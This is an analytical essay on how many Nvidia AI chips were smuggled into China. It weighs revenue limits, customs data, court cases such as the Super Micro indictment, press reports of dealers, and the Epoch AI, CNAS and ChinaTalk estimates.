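maximum number of chips = computing revenue ÷ lowest plausible price per chip

Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing products was $162.4 billion in fiscal 2026. That would be 3.2 million chips at $50,000 each, or 4.8 million at $34,000. Those prices are for chips in finished servers. Nvidia earns less per chip when it sells only the boards, so a cautious upper limit uses a lower price, such as $25,000, which gives about 6.5 million chips. Estimates of where Nvidia's chips went that year, including smuggled ones, cannot total more than that. Researchers also use revenue in this way to estimate the world's compute stock.

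The limit, however, rules out only extreme claims about smuggling. The Financial Times estimated that $1 billion in chips was smuggled over about three months in 2025, which is less than 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a single quarter of that year. Five times as much smuggling would also fit within the total.

Revenue by region also helps in interpreting customs figures. Taiwan reported about $5.3 billion of "GPU" exports to Malaysia between February and April 2025. In a fiscal quarter covering almost the same dates, Nvidia earned only $1.07 billion from all customers outside the United States, Taiwan and China. If the exports were Nvidia servers, companies from those three places must have bought most of the chips inside them. This is consistent with American cloud companies, Taiwanese server makers and Chinese companies equipping data centres in Malaysia. In that case, little-known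 Malaysian firms are unlikely to have bought most of the chips directly from Nvidia, although they could have bought servers from a reseller.

The same check works for Taiwan's exports as a whole. Taiwan exported about $192 billion of data-processing machines in the first eight months of 2026. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the same months was about $224 billion, assuming sales were even within each quarter. Networking made up about a sixth of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2026, and subtracting that share leaves about $188 billion, almost as much as the value of all the machines Taiwan exported. But finished servers cost more than the Nvidia parts in them, and Taiwan also exports many computers without any Nvidia parts. A count of Taiwan's server exports alone would therefore miss a substantial part of Nvidia's output, which must have left Taiwan as boards or other components, or reached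 buyers from factories elsewhere, such as those in Mexico and the United States.

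## What court cases and press investigations reveal

Nvidia's accounts record sales only to its direct customers, and customs records depend on what senders declare. Criminal investigators can find out more by searching phones, demanding bank and company records, inspecting warehouses and offering suspects lighter sentences in return for information. Reporters have none of these powers, but they can talk to dealers and insiders in China, where US investigators cannot work freely.

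### Messages, payments, orders and serial numbers

Private messages can show that a sender knew the declared destination was false, and criminal cases usually depend on proving that knowledge. In March 2026 US authorities charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a WeChat exchange from the court records. Kelly had allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could move Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Within half an hour Zheng told him to delete all references to China because they would "draw attention from US government".

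Bank records can point to the real buyer. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. EarthMade, a Californian computer dealer, took in more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Shipping companies have no obvious reason to pay for the goods they move, so these payments suggest that someone else was the customer.

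A seller's internal records show what its staff suspected and who overruled them. Serial numbers are the most specific evidence because they can tie one machine to an invoice, a shipment and a building, but shipment records rarely include them.

### Grading the evidence

Reports on smuggling mix court findings with accusations and rumours. The main kinds of evidence differ in who has tested them:

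| Evidence | What stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or guilty plea | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, or the defendant's own admission in court | Hsu and Hao Global |
| Indictment | A grand jury found probable cause after hearing only the prosecution | EarthMade's owner |
| Criminal complaint | A judge found probable cause in an agent's sworn statement | Zheng, Kelly and English |
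| Official statement | An agency's reputation, sometimes with secret evidence | The US statement on Megaspeed |
| Reporting from documents or named people | Editors, and readers who can check the documents | The New York Times's analysis of trade records |
| Anonymous reporting | Editors alone | Reports that name the buyer in the Super Micro case |

These grades apply to individual claims, and one case can contain claims of very different strength. Hsu's plea establishes that he smuggled chips, but the value of the chips that reached China is uncertain. The $160 million in his case covers H100s and H200s that he and others "exported and attempted to export", and the United States seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

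The order in the table is also only a rough guide. For example, an honest customs entry may be better evidence of how many servers entered a country than an indictment is.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, the American company that Singapore's police had asked for information. On 19 March 2026 a court in New York unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

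The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They got a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China, although nobody involved had a licence.

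Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often mistakenly give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. At $34,000 to $50,000 per chip, that is 10,000 to 15,000 accelerators in about three weeks. Prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole period, so the total should be well above $510 million, but the public allegations don't include a figure for it.

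Company-1 brought Super Micro nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point its eleventh most profitable customer, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Super Micro's compliance staff paused shipments to Company-1 for an audit in October 2024. They imposed another hold in April 2025 but soon lifted it, just as the heaviest alleged diversion began.

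Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to remove these holds. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, adds that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. By the power figures used earlier for Malaysia, $2.5 billion of AI servers would need about 120 megawatts, including cooling. An electricity bill would have been much harder to fake convincingly than a lease, because the power company keeps its own copy.

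### The replica servers

The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers during a visit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all. Company-1 also allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment away from the site during the visit.

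Even if the count of 2,107 servers was genuine, at eight chips each they would be worth roughly $570 million to $840 million, only a quarter to a third of what Company-1 bought over the two years. The audit may have covered only some sites or orders. If it covered all of them, the low total should have worried the auditors as much as the condition of the machines.

Several days after the audit, BIS asked Super Micro to hold all shipments to Company-1. In December, BIS sent its own officer to inspect the purchases. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker in the warehouse moving labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then posed as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer and answered the officer's questions.

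Anyone who tracks chips by counting labelled boxes can be misled, because the person who controls a box can change its sticker. An inspector is far more likely to notice a replica by switching on a sample of servers and reading the numbers stored in the hardware. The camera footage was strong evidence of the failed deception because it showed the preparations as well as the result.

### The unnamed buyer and the state of the case

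Bloomberg's anonymous sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI effort, and said that Alibaba was one of several final customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any involvement and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

Import records give some independent support for the identification of OBON. Its imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 audit, rose in April and May 2025, and slowed again before the August audit. The October fall is stronger evidence than the spring rise, because it coincides with a pause that concerned one customer, whereas many buyers in the region were rushing to import in the spring before the planned start of the AI Diffusion Rule. The claim about Alibaba has no comparable support and still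 depends on the anonymous sources.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Sun has therefore admitted part of the prosecutors' account, but his plea does not settle what Liaw did.

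Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan. Super Micro said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company has also received a grand jury subpoena about its compliance programme and inquiries from BIS and foreign authorities, according to Gerut (2026, *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*).

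### Other prosecutions

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. At $34,000 per chip, their exports and attempted exports between October 2024 and May 2025 would amount to about 4,700 chips. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who ran technology businesses in New York and Virginia. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a company that did not exist, and that the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty.

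That description would hide the product from a customs officer, but it may have made little difference to the statistics, because Nvidia's accelerators already belong under the tariff code for computer parts.

On the day prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, the US government said it would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips involved. A chip's legal status can change between the offence and the trial, so a series of smuggling cases does not cover one fixed category of goods.

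In a Florida case reported by Fortune (2025), four men allegedly sent chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say one of the companies involved, a Tampa estate agency, never completed a property deal. They told the court that 400 A100s, the equivalent of 126 H100s, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. In May 2026 the government was seeking to keep the H200s.

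The EarthMade indictment is much larger. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse the company's owner, Greg Lui, of using false paperwork and third countries to smuggle servers to China. The sales took place in 2023 and 2024, and police arrested him on 1 October 2026. He allegedly placed one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips. An FBI official said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government, but the charges of unlicensed exports, smuggling and money laundering don't require prosecutors to prove that. The case has not gone to trial.

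Singapore used its fraud law to address a similar problem. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about who would use their servers, in transactions worth about US$390 million. Singapore's home affairs minister said that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, might contain Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. The prosecutors must prove that the men lied to suppliers, but not that the servers reached China, so a conviction would not establish that the servers went there. In mid-2025 the court adjourned the case while the prosecution waited for information from abroad.

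The table below compares the cases with what monthly trade statistics alone would have shown. It includes the Thailand case, in which the Department of Justice alleges that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023.

| Case | Quantity | Chips | Declared route | Evidence | What trade statistics would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5bn sold, at least $510m allegedly diverted in spring 2025 | B200, H100, H200 | United States and Taiwan to Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, indictment of two others | Normal server exports to Taiwan and then Southeast Asia |
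| Hao Global | At least $160m, including attempts | H100, H200 | United States to false recipients | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company | Computer parts leaving the United States, about $20m a month |
| EarthMade | Over $300m | Controlled US GPUs | United States to Malaysia and Singapore | Indictment | Slightly higher exports to both countries |
| Singapore | About $390m | Possibly Nvidia | Singapore to Malaysia | Fraud charges | Re-exports to Malaysia, or nothing if the goods were in transit |
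| Florida | 400 chips | A100 | United States to Malaysia and Thailand | Indictment and prosecutors' statements in court | No visible change |
| Thailand | None, because the sale failed | A100, H100 and A800 under discussion | United States to Thailand | Criminal complaint | Nothing |

Only the $510 million flow is large enough to stand out. In a country that imports few servers, it would produce an obvious peak within one or two months. But the peak would coincide with the general rush before 15 May 2025, and the statistics would list the servers under the buyer's country, which the exporter had properly declared. Investigators could have used customs totals to decide where to look, but would not have known from them what they would find.

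### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, a buyer in a permitted country claimed to be the final user, and the first leg was a normal commercial shipment. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the export papers seemed valid on departure because exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time. The false statement was about what would happen to the chips after that shipment.

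The buyers also tended to be poor matches for their orders. An estate agency had no evident use for AI chips, and Company-1 apparently lacked the data-centre space for the servers it bought. Sellers can check for such mismatches before shipping. In the Thailand case, a supplier's compliance controls reportedly stopped the 750-server order, and a later attempt to buy 500 also failed. Super Micro's staff repeatedly raised concerns about Company-1, but the sales continued, allegedly because people with authority inside the company wanted them to.

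Greg Thomas, who runs a company that monitors grey markets for chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good". The resale market in China gives an idea of how much money is involved.

### Dealers and prices inside China

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many claimed to receive dozens of chips each month. The Journal also described a student who carried six chips from Singapore to China in his luggage. The next month the New York Times reported that representatives of 11 companies in China said they sold or transported banned chips. One businessman showed the Times messages about a $103 million delivery of servers with more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

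These statements come from dealers, who have an interest in exaggerating their stock. The $103 million delivery is better evidence because it comes with messages and a price. That price works out at around $50,000 per chip, about 50% more than the $34,000 in Megaspeed's customs records. A mark-up of that size would be plausible for a smuggled product.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 132 online listings for controlled AI chips in its 2025 work on smuggling. The count shows that the market was easy to find, but it is a poor measure of volume. One listing might offer a single chip or a thousand, several dealers can advertise the same batch, and some dealers may have no chips to deliver. Listings for A100s could also refer to old stock that entered China lawfully.

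Repairs are a different kind of evidence, because the customers must already have the hardware. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from sale to China, and that one could repair up to 500 a month. Nvidia argues that diversion is a "recipe for failure" because the company provides no service for diverted systems. Independent repairs weaken that argument for ordinary servers, although they may be a poor substitute for Nvidia's support in a large modern cluster.

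The best-documented estimate of volume is from the Financial Times, which found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. It drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The most popular product was the B200, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. A server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to $489,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States. In mid-May the price had been over 4 million yuan.

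The $1 billion is therefore probably measured in Chinese resale prices. At $489,000 per server, it would buy about 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, which would have cost perhaps $670 million at American prices. Indictments and customs totals use invoice prices from earlier in the supply chain, so comparing them with the $1 billion requires correcting for the price difference first.

The dates also suggest that the prosecutors and the Financial Times may have been describing some of the same servers at opposite ends of the route. Prosecutors place the $510 million diversion between late April and mid-May 2025, and the Financial Times found that prices fell in the following weeks, as they would after a sudden increase in supply. No public document connects the two accounts, but the overlap is likely enough that the two amounts should not count as separate evidence of volume.

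### Which smuggling comes to light

Nobody knows what share of diverted chips ever appears in a court case or press report. This share, called the detection rate, probably differs between kinds of smuggling.

US courts mainly hear cases about schemes with an American connection. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions, and those cases involve US warehouses, US companies or people whom US police could arrest. If a Taiwanese builder sells servers to a Malaysian reseller, who sends them to China and is paid through banks in Asia, US export law may still apply, but the evidence and the suspects are all abroad. Prosecutors have charged Chang, for example, but he remains in Taiwan.

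In August 2026, Taiwan's prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. At eight chips per server, that is about 600 accelerators. This is small compared with the Super Micro case, but the B300 is a much newer model than the A100s in the Florida case.

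Cases also become public long after the events they describe. The Thailand order dates from October 2023, and charges followed in March 2026. The sales in the EarthMade indictment ended about two years before Lui's arrest. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer who specialises in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. The 2026 prosecutions therefore mostly show what happened from 2023 to 2025. If smugglers changed their routes or moved to the newest rack-sized systems in 2026, court records may not show it until 2028.

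The number of cases can rise because investigators uncover a larger share of smuggling, even if the total amount smuggled stays the same. Suppose smugglers divert 100,000 chips in each of two years, and investigators uncover 5% in the first and 15% in the second. The number of chips in court records would triple from 5,000 to 15,000. Enforcement has been growing. The Thailand case was the fifth US chip-diversion case since August 2025, according to Bloomberg, and the administration has asked for funds to double the workforce that administers export controls.

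It is unclear whether the known cases are larger or smaller than the unknown ones. Large orders are more likely to be noticed by compliance staff, and they involve more people who might talk. Small smugglers, like the Journal's student, leave few records but may also take fewer precautions. Reporters are more likely to find dealers who advertise than a company that quietly supplies one big customer. In some known cases, such as the failed Thai orders, no chips were moved, so these cases are evidence of demand and of working controls but added nothing to China's stock.

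## Estimating the total number of smuggled chips

The total of known cases could be too low, because most smuggling may go unnoticed, or too high, because some allegations may be false. Three groups have tried to correct for both problems. The most detailed attempt is Epoch AI's April 2026 model, which gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power, not counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the top of the range, they would make up most of it.

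### Monte Carlo simulation

Epoch AI had to guess several numbers in its calculation, so it used a Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain number, the researchers choose a range and decide which values within it are more likely. A computer then draws one random value for each number, calculates a total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range is what remains after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

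A simulation shows how much total uncertainty the guesses create, but it adds no information about smuggling. If the researchers chose a bad range for one of the numbers, running more simulations will not correct it.

Epoch AI estimates the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from alleged cases of chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, and the resale estimate starts from the dealers who sell smuggled chips in China. Epoch AI reasons that the two estimates should roughly agree because every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold.

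### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed's missing chips for about 111,000, so these two cases make up 89% of the total. The other ten cases range from about 10,000 chips to six, which a student had in his luggage.

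The calculation discounts this list for false or exaggerated allegations and then divides by the detection rate:

total = chips in known allegations × share of allegations that is accurate ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median for accuracy is 80%, and its median for the detection rate is 24.5%. A simple version with these values gives

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own median estimate of diversion is much lower, at about 530,000, because its model also discounts individual cases. The list includes all $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought from Super Micro. Prosecutors say that "most" of these servers went to China but specify only $510 million worth, so Epoch AI lets the diverted value vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, it lets the number of diverted chips vary between zero and 50,000.

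Using the midpoint of both ranges reduces the list from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100-equivalents and the simple total from 920,000 to about 625,000. A total of 530,000 would require a list of about 162,000. Doubts about the smaller cases and the uneven shape of the distributions probably explain the remaining difference.

### The detection rate

The detection rate affects the diversion estimate more than any other number. The table shows the estimate at different detection rates, first for the full list and then for the 162,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's median implies.

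| Detection rate | Total from the full list | Total after case-by-case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| 24.5% | 920,000 | 530,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 216,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 162,000 |

The total changes by a factor of eight between 10% and 80%, but by a factor of only about 1.5 over Epoch AI's whole range for the accuracy of the allegations, 61% to 94%.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The model probably uses the footnote's range, because its median detection rate of 24.5% is 2.45 times 10%, and 60% is 2.45 times the median, as expected from the kind of skewed distribution that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. The difference matters only for the low end of the estimate of smuggled chips.

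The assumed detection rate of about 25% is based on comparisons with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a company that has diverted servers for two years can reconstruct its earlier deals from invoices and messages, whereas customs officers who seize a shipment of drugs find only that shipment.

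That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it does not show what the rate is. Tax authorities can audit people in their own country, whereas US investigators cannot work freely in China. Grunewald and Fist (2025) report in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper, that BIS had just six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

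The detection rate also depends heavily on who is investigating. If Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is right, the roughly 400 chips that C4ADS traced through shipment records are less than 0.1% of the total.

Applying one detection rate to the whole list is also a problem because two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for most of the chips on it. Dividing by about a quarter assumes that for every chip in those cases, three more went through schemes that nobody has noticed, whether a few of similar size or hundreds of small ones. If very large schemes are easier to notice, these two cases should have a higher detection rate, and the estimated total would be lower.

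### Counting dealers and their sales

The resale estimate uses a different formula:

total = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

Epoch AI took its 2024 figures for the number of distributors and their average sales from Grunewald and Fist. They started from the roughly 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal had found and assumed that the true number could be anywhere from about half to double that, giving a range of 38 to 150. They also assumed that the average distributor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

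Some large buyers may arrange their own smuggling without using a dealer that reporters could find. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82% of smuggled chips, with a range of 57% to 96%. Taking the middle of the ranges for dealers and sales, measured in ratios, together with Epoch AI's median of 82% gives a rough total for 2024:

75 dealers × 1,565 chips ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The estimate of sales per dealer is the weakest part of this calculation. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports suggest an average of about 200 chips per dealer per year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist chose a much higher range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid publicity. That reasoning is plausible, but most of the estimated total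 then comes from a few very large dealers whose number is unknown.

Epoch AI also had to decide how closely dealers' sales rise and fall together in its simulation. It combined a shock that affects the whole market with differences between individual dealers. Drawing one average for all dealers would have made the range of totals too wide, while drawing a separate value for each dealer would have made it too narrow, because high and low values would mostly cancel out.

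For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also raised the upper end of its sales estimate for April to July, when the US ban on the H20 increased demand for smuggled chips. It based this increase mainly on a Financial Times report that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in those months.

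The resale median comes to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Averaging the two estimates

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one random result from each and averaging them. It gives more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Yet the combined median of 660,000 is above the midpoint between 530,000 and 700,000.

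This happens because both distributions are lopsided: results can be far above the median, but they can't fall below zero. Suppose each distribution had only three equally likely results of 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million, so that each median was 500,000. The averages of the nine possible pairs would be 300,000, 400,000 (twice), 500,000, 650,000 (twice), 750,000 (twice) and 1 million. Their median is 650,000, because five of the nine pairs include a result of 1 million, which brings their average to at least 650,000.

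The same example shows why averaging narrows the range. Each side has a one in three chance of producing 1 million, but the average reaches 1 million only if both sides do, which happens one time in nine. In Epoch AI's model, the top of the range is about nine times the bottom for diversion, ten times for resale, and 5.5 times for the two combined.

A narrower range is justified only if the errors in the diversion and resale estimates are unrelated. Five cases appear on both lists, but they contain only about 9,300 chips, or 6% of the diversion list. The $1 billion of chips reported by the Financial Times could also overlap with the Super Micro servers. The diversion estimate depends mainly on two large cases and the resale estimate on assumptions about dealers, so their rough agreement lends some support to both.

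The method used to combine the two estimates makes little difference. A common alternative for independent measurements of the same quantity is to multiply their probability distributions, which favours values that are plausible under both. That would give a median of about 600,000 and a range of roughly 270,000 to 1.3 million.

Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates. For 2024, it divided the annual total between quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier. The rise from about 18% of the year's total in the first quarter to 33% in the last therefore reflects Nvidia's output, not observed smuggling.

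### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought roughly 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of under 20,000 to almost 800,000. They modelled smuggling by small dealers and also a route in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, order large quantities directly and send some of the chips to China. For this route, they assumed one to ten companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle values give about 65,000 smuggled chips.

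But Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. If the allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed are true, both cases closely match this route, and they now make up most of Epoch AI's list. Much of the alleged diversion took place in 2025, so the guess for 2024 may still have been reasonable.

A newer estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article on the China-focused newsletter's website. ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which produced a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents and a total of 452,000 for both years. (Epoch AI dates this work to April 2025, but it takes account of the Super Micro indictment of March 2026.)

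| Median estimate | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | none | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range, both years | none | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

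Epoch AI's total is slightly more than the sum of its annual figures because medians do not add up exactly.

Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates are closer in number of chips than in total computing power because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. A B200 has about 2.5 times the throughput of an H100.

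For 2024, ChinaTalk counted every smuggled chip as one H100-equivalent. The 140,000 chips in the CNAS model include many older A100s and equal only about 103,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Using that figure, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips make up 16% of Chinese computing power, while Epoch AI estimates about a third. Most of the difference comes from what they count as Chinese computing power. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 1 million that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Without those, smuggled chips would make up a quarter of ChinaTalk's total.

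### Shared sources behind the three estimates

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources and assumptions. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged. Epoch AI took its range for the number of dealers in 2024 and most of its assumptions about their sales from CNAS. All three rely on the same few investigations by the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, for feedback.

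The 2024 figures are therefore close to a single estimate adjusted in three different ways. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI used some of the same new evidence. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

Gregory Allen's 2025 congressional testimony provides only limited additional support, because its main quantitative evidence, eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, comes from The Information's 2024 reporting, which CNAS and Epoch AI also used. The testimony does add new information from industry sources, who told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

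On 30 April 2026 Epoch AI added the estimate of smuggled chips to its data on who owns the world's AI chips. Anyone who calculates China's computing power from those data now includes the estimate, so later research could repeat it without testing it.

Earlier forecasts are another reason for caution about the ranges. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, considered the same two routes, small orders through shell companies and bulk orders through cloud companies. They thought smugglers could bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025 (95% range: 150 to 200,000) if they tried to operate on a large scale and governments took no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's median for 2025, 280,000 chips, is above that range. Most of the change came from new press reports about the size of deals, so further reports could move the estimates just as far.

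### A comparison with trade data

Epoch AI has since looked for smuggling in trade records rather than in evidence from journalists or prosecutors. *Geopolitics of AI*, an index of its research, summarises a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mirror-statistics gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 3.8), or about −1.85, far below the normal level.

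Smugglers who declared servers falsely in Malaysia but truthfully in China would leave such a gap. The missing $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 to 94,000 accelerators at $34,000 to $50,000 each. That is 14% to 20% of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate.

Lawful trade could explain part of the gap. If a company in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong, while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers could also contain no accelerators, or contain H20s, which China could lawfully import until April 2025.

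Even so, this is the best independent support so far for the smuggling of tens of thousands of chips. It cannot confirm a total of several hundred thousand, because most of those chips would have had to come through other countries or under false descriptions in China as well.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia has long disputed that smuggling happens on a large scale. In 2025 its chief executive said he had seen no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. When The Information reported that smugglers were setting up data centres to pass inspections and then taking them apart, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had not seen "any substantiation" of such "phantom datacenters".

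The White House also played down smuggling, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, published just after the Super Micro indictment. Responding to the charges, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because it does not service diverted systems. By October 2026, the company was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That article concerns 32 banned B300 chips that Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified in China Telecom's network, though Lava could not establish where the chips physically were.

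As the sceptics say, nobody has proved the large totals. Courts have not tested most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list, and Grunewald and Fist admit that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. They also use their estimate to argue for a larger BIS budget, so they, like Nvidia, are not neutral in the policy debate.

The second-largest case, Megaspeed, may also have an innocent explanation. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting additional warehouses. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It also said it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. If all of Megaspeed's chips are accounted for, the simple version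 of Epoch AI's calculation falls from 920,000 to about 560,000.

A stricter sceptic could count only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specify and the smaller cases, leaving out all of Megaspeed's chips. That leaves about 59,000 H100-equivalents, or 47,000 after multiplying by 80% to adjust for accuracy. Even if investigators and reporters had found every smuggled chip, that would be enough for several large AI clusters. If they had found 24.5% of them, the total would be about 190,000. The claim that there is "no evidence" is therefore hard to defend, but a total well below Epoch AI's range is still possible.

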